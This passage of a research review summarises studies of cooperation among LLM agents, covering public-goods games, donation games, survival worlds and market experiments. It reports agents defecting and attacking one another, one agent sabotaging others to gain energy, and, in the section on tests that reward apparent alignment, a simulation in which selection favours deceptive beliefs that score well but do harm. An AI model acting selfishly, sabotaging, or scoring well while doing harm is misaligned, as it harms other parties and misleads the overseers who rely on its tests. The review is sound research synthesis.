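*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each had an AI assistant. Each user could choose one of three models and tell it to act selfishly or for the group. Users tended to copy others who earned more. In one game, each assistant could keep a unit or put it into a pool, which was doubled and shared equally among the group. An assistant in a group of four got back half of each unit it contributed, while one in a group of 64 got back about 3 per cent.

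Willis and colleagues scored total earnings from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 100 for the best. After 2,000 generations of copying, groups of four scored 65 in the pool game and groups of 64 scored 4. The small groups also did better than the large ones in the other two games, scoring 57 against 23 in preventing a disaster and 91 against 15 in sharing a natural resource. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish assistants.

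Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped cooperation survive in small groups. By chance, some groups of four contained only cooperative assistants. These groups earned more than selfish groups and attracted imitators. Contributing to the pool also reduced an assistant's own earnings much less in a small group. In every game, assistants saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones, so they could not single out a free-rider.

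Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had given agents some of this missing information. Twelve agents took turns giving resources to a partner, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how much the recipient had last given, and how much the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and newcomers based their strategies on the survivors' advice.

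Over ten generations, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative in three of five runs. Those using GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five, and those using Gemini 1.5 Flash did not reliably become more cooperative. Cooperation among the Claude agents grew less when donors could see only the recipient's own last gift. Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend resources to punish a partner. The Claude agents became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. The Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent and made one another poorer.

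Small differences at the start may have mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. New Claude agents may also have tended to write more generous strategies regardless of selection. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out because they had no neutral condition. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that the same rules can produce opposite results with different agents.

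### Pressures that increased cooperation

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents in a small world where they had to eat each turn to stay alive. They made 11 or 12 trades per game when they needed 2 units of food a turn, and 29 when they needed 5. When they needed 7, they made only 8 trades because most of them soon died. Moderate scarcity may have encouraged trade, but it did not make the agents peaceful. In the game with 29 trades, they attacked one another 61 times and only two survived.

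In another version, agents needed only 2 units of food a turn to survive, but they competed for mates. Half of them could propose reproduction, and the other half could accept or refuse. There were no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the two survival games with the same food requirement. An agent that killed one from the other half lost a possible mate, but this does not explain why agents also spared rivals in their own half. The mating game also had a smaller map, fewer turns and extra actions. Pasichnyk ran this game and most of the survival settings only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

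Rivalry between teams had a similar effect in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025). Two teams of three agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. With two of the three models tested, agents cooperated most when their teams were competing and they also played against their own teammates. Part of this increase is to be expected, because cooperating with a teammate raises the team's score. But the agents also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they did not know which team their opponent was on.

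AI agents' behaviour may depend more on their owners' instructions than on the pressure to survive. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models spent energy on every token, earned it by answering questions, and shut down when it ran out. When instructed to maximise their own energy, they never donated any in the main experiment. When they were instructed to maximise the group's energy, one agent spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations, and some agents gave away so much that they shut down. In a version that allowed sabotage, only one agent used it, four times in all, and only when pursuing its own energy.

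### Tests that reward apparent alignment

Developers can also select for good conduct by testing models and building on those that do well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a mathematical simulation, without language models, to study how this could fail. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. A deceptive belief scores well but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more copies.

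In Eicher's simulation, when test scores were unrelated to true value, a quarter of the beliefs were deceptive at the start, meaning that they were harmful but scored well. Selection raised this share to about 35 per cent because it kept these beliefs and removed harmful ones that scored badly. When scores matched true value perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive.

Making the tests track true value better over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores, which could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. When Eicher only added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, the models' true value fell. Combining both changes with random variation in beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. These figures depend on invented distributions of beliefs, and nobody knows how closely real tests track a model's effect on the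 world.

### Who could detect cheating

The table compares the studies in which conduct clearly depended on what others could see.

| Study | What was rewarded | Who could detect bad conduct | What the harmed party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, errors fined | Correct answers | The market, every time | Collect a fine |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, tokens charged | Short answers | Nobody in the market | Nothing |
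| El and Zou | An audience's preference | A separate model, afterwards | Choose the other message, without knowing which was true |
| Ying and colleagues | Winning a contract | An auditor with no power | Nothing after choosing |
| Willis and colleagues | Earnings | Players saw totals, not names | Stop cooperating with everyone |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Resources | The next donor | Nothing directly, but later donors could give less |

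Conduct mostly got worse when those who could refuse a deal did not know who was cheating. It improved when errors led to fines, and in some groups where donors could see a recipient's record. Medieval merchants also relied on such records. But these studies used different models and tasks, and GPT-4o agents failed to cooperate even with the information that helped Claude agents. The best evidence that records matter is therefore that Claude agents cooperated less when Vallinder and Hughes shortened the records.

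*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that earlier research on AI agents in markets mostly diagnosed dishonesty or tried to change the models, and neglected the incentives a marketplace's operator controls. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market for studying such incentives. Sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers discover it after paying, and each seller has a public reputation. A cheated buyer can go elsewhere next time, as the customers of Smith's dealer could.

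Buyers in such a market can still protect only themselves. El and Zou note that the harm from disinformation usually falls on the public, but in their simulation only the audience's preferences affected the training. None of these experiments gave people outside the market a way to object.
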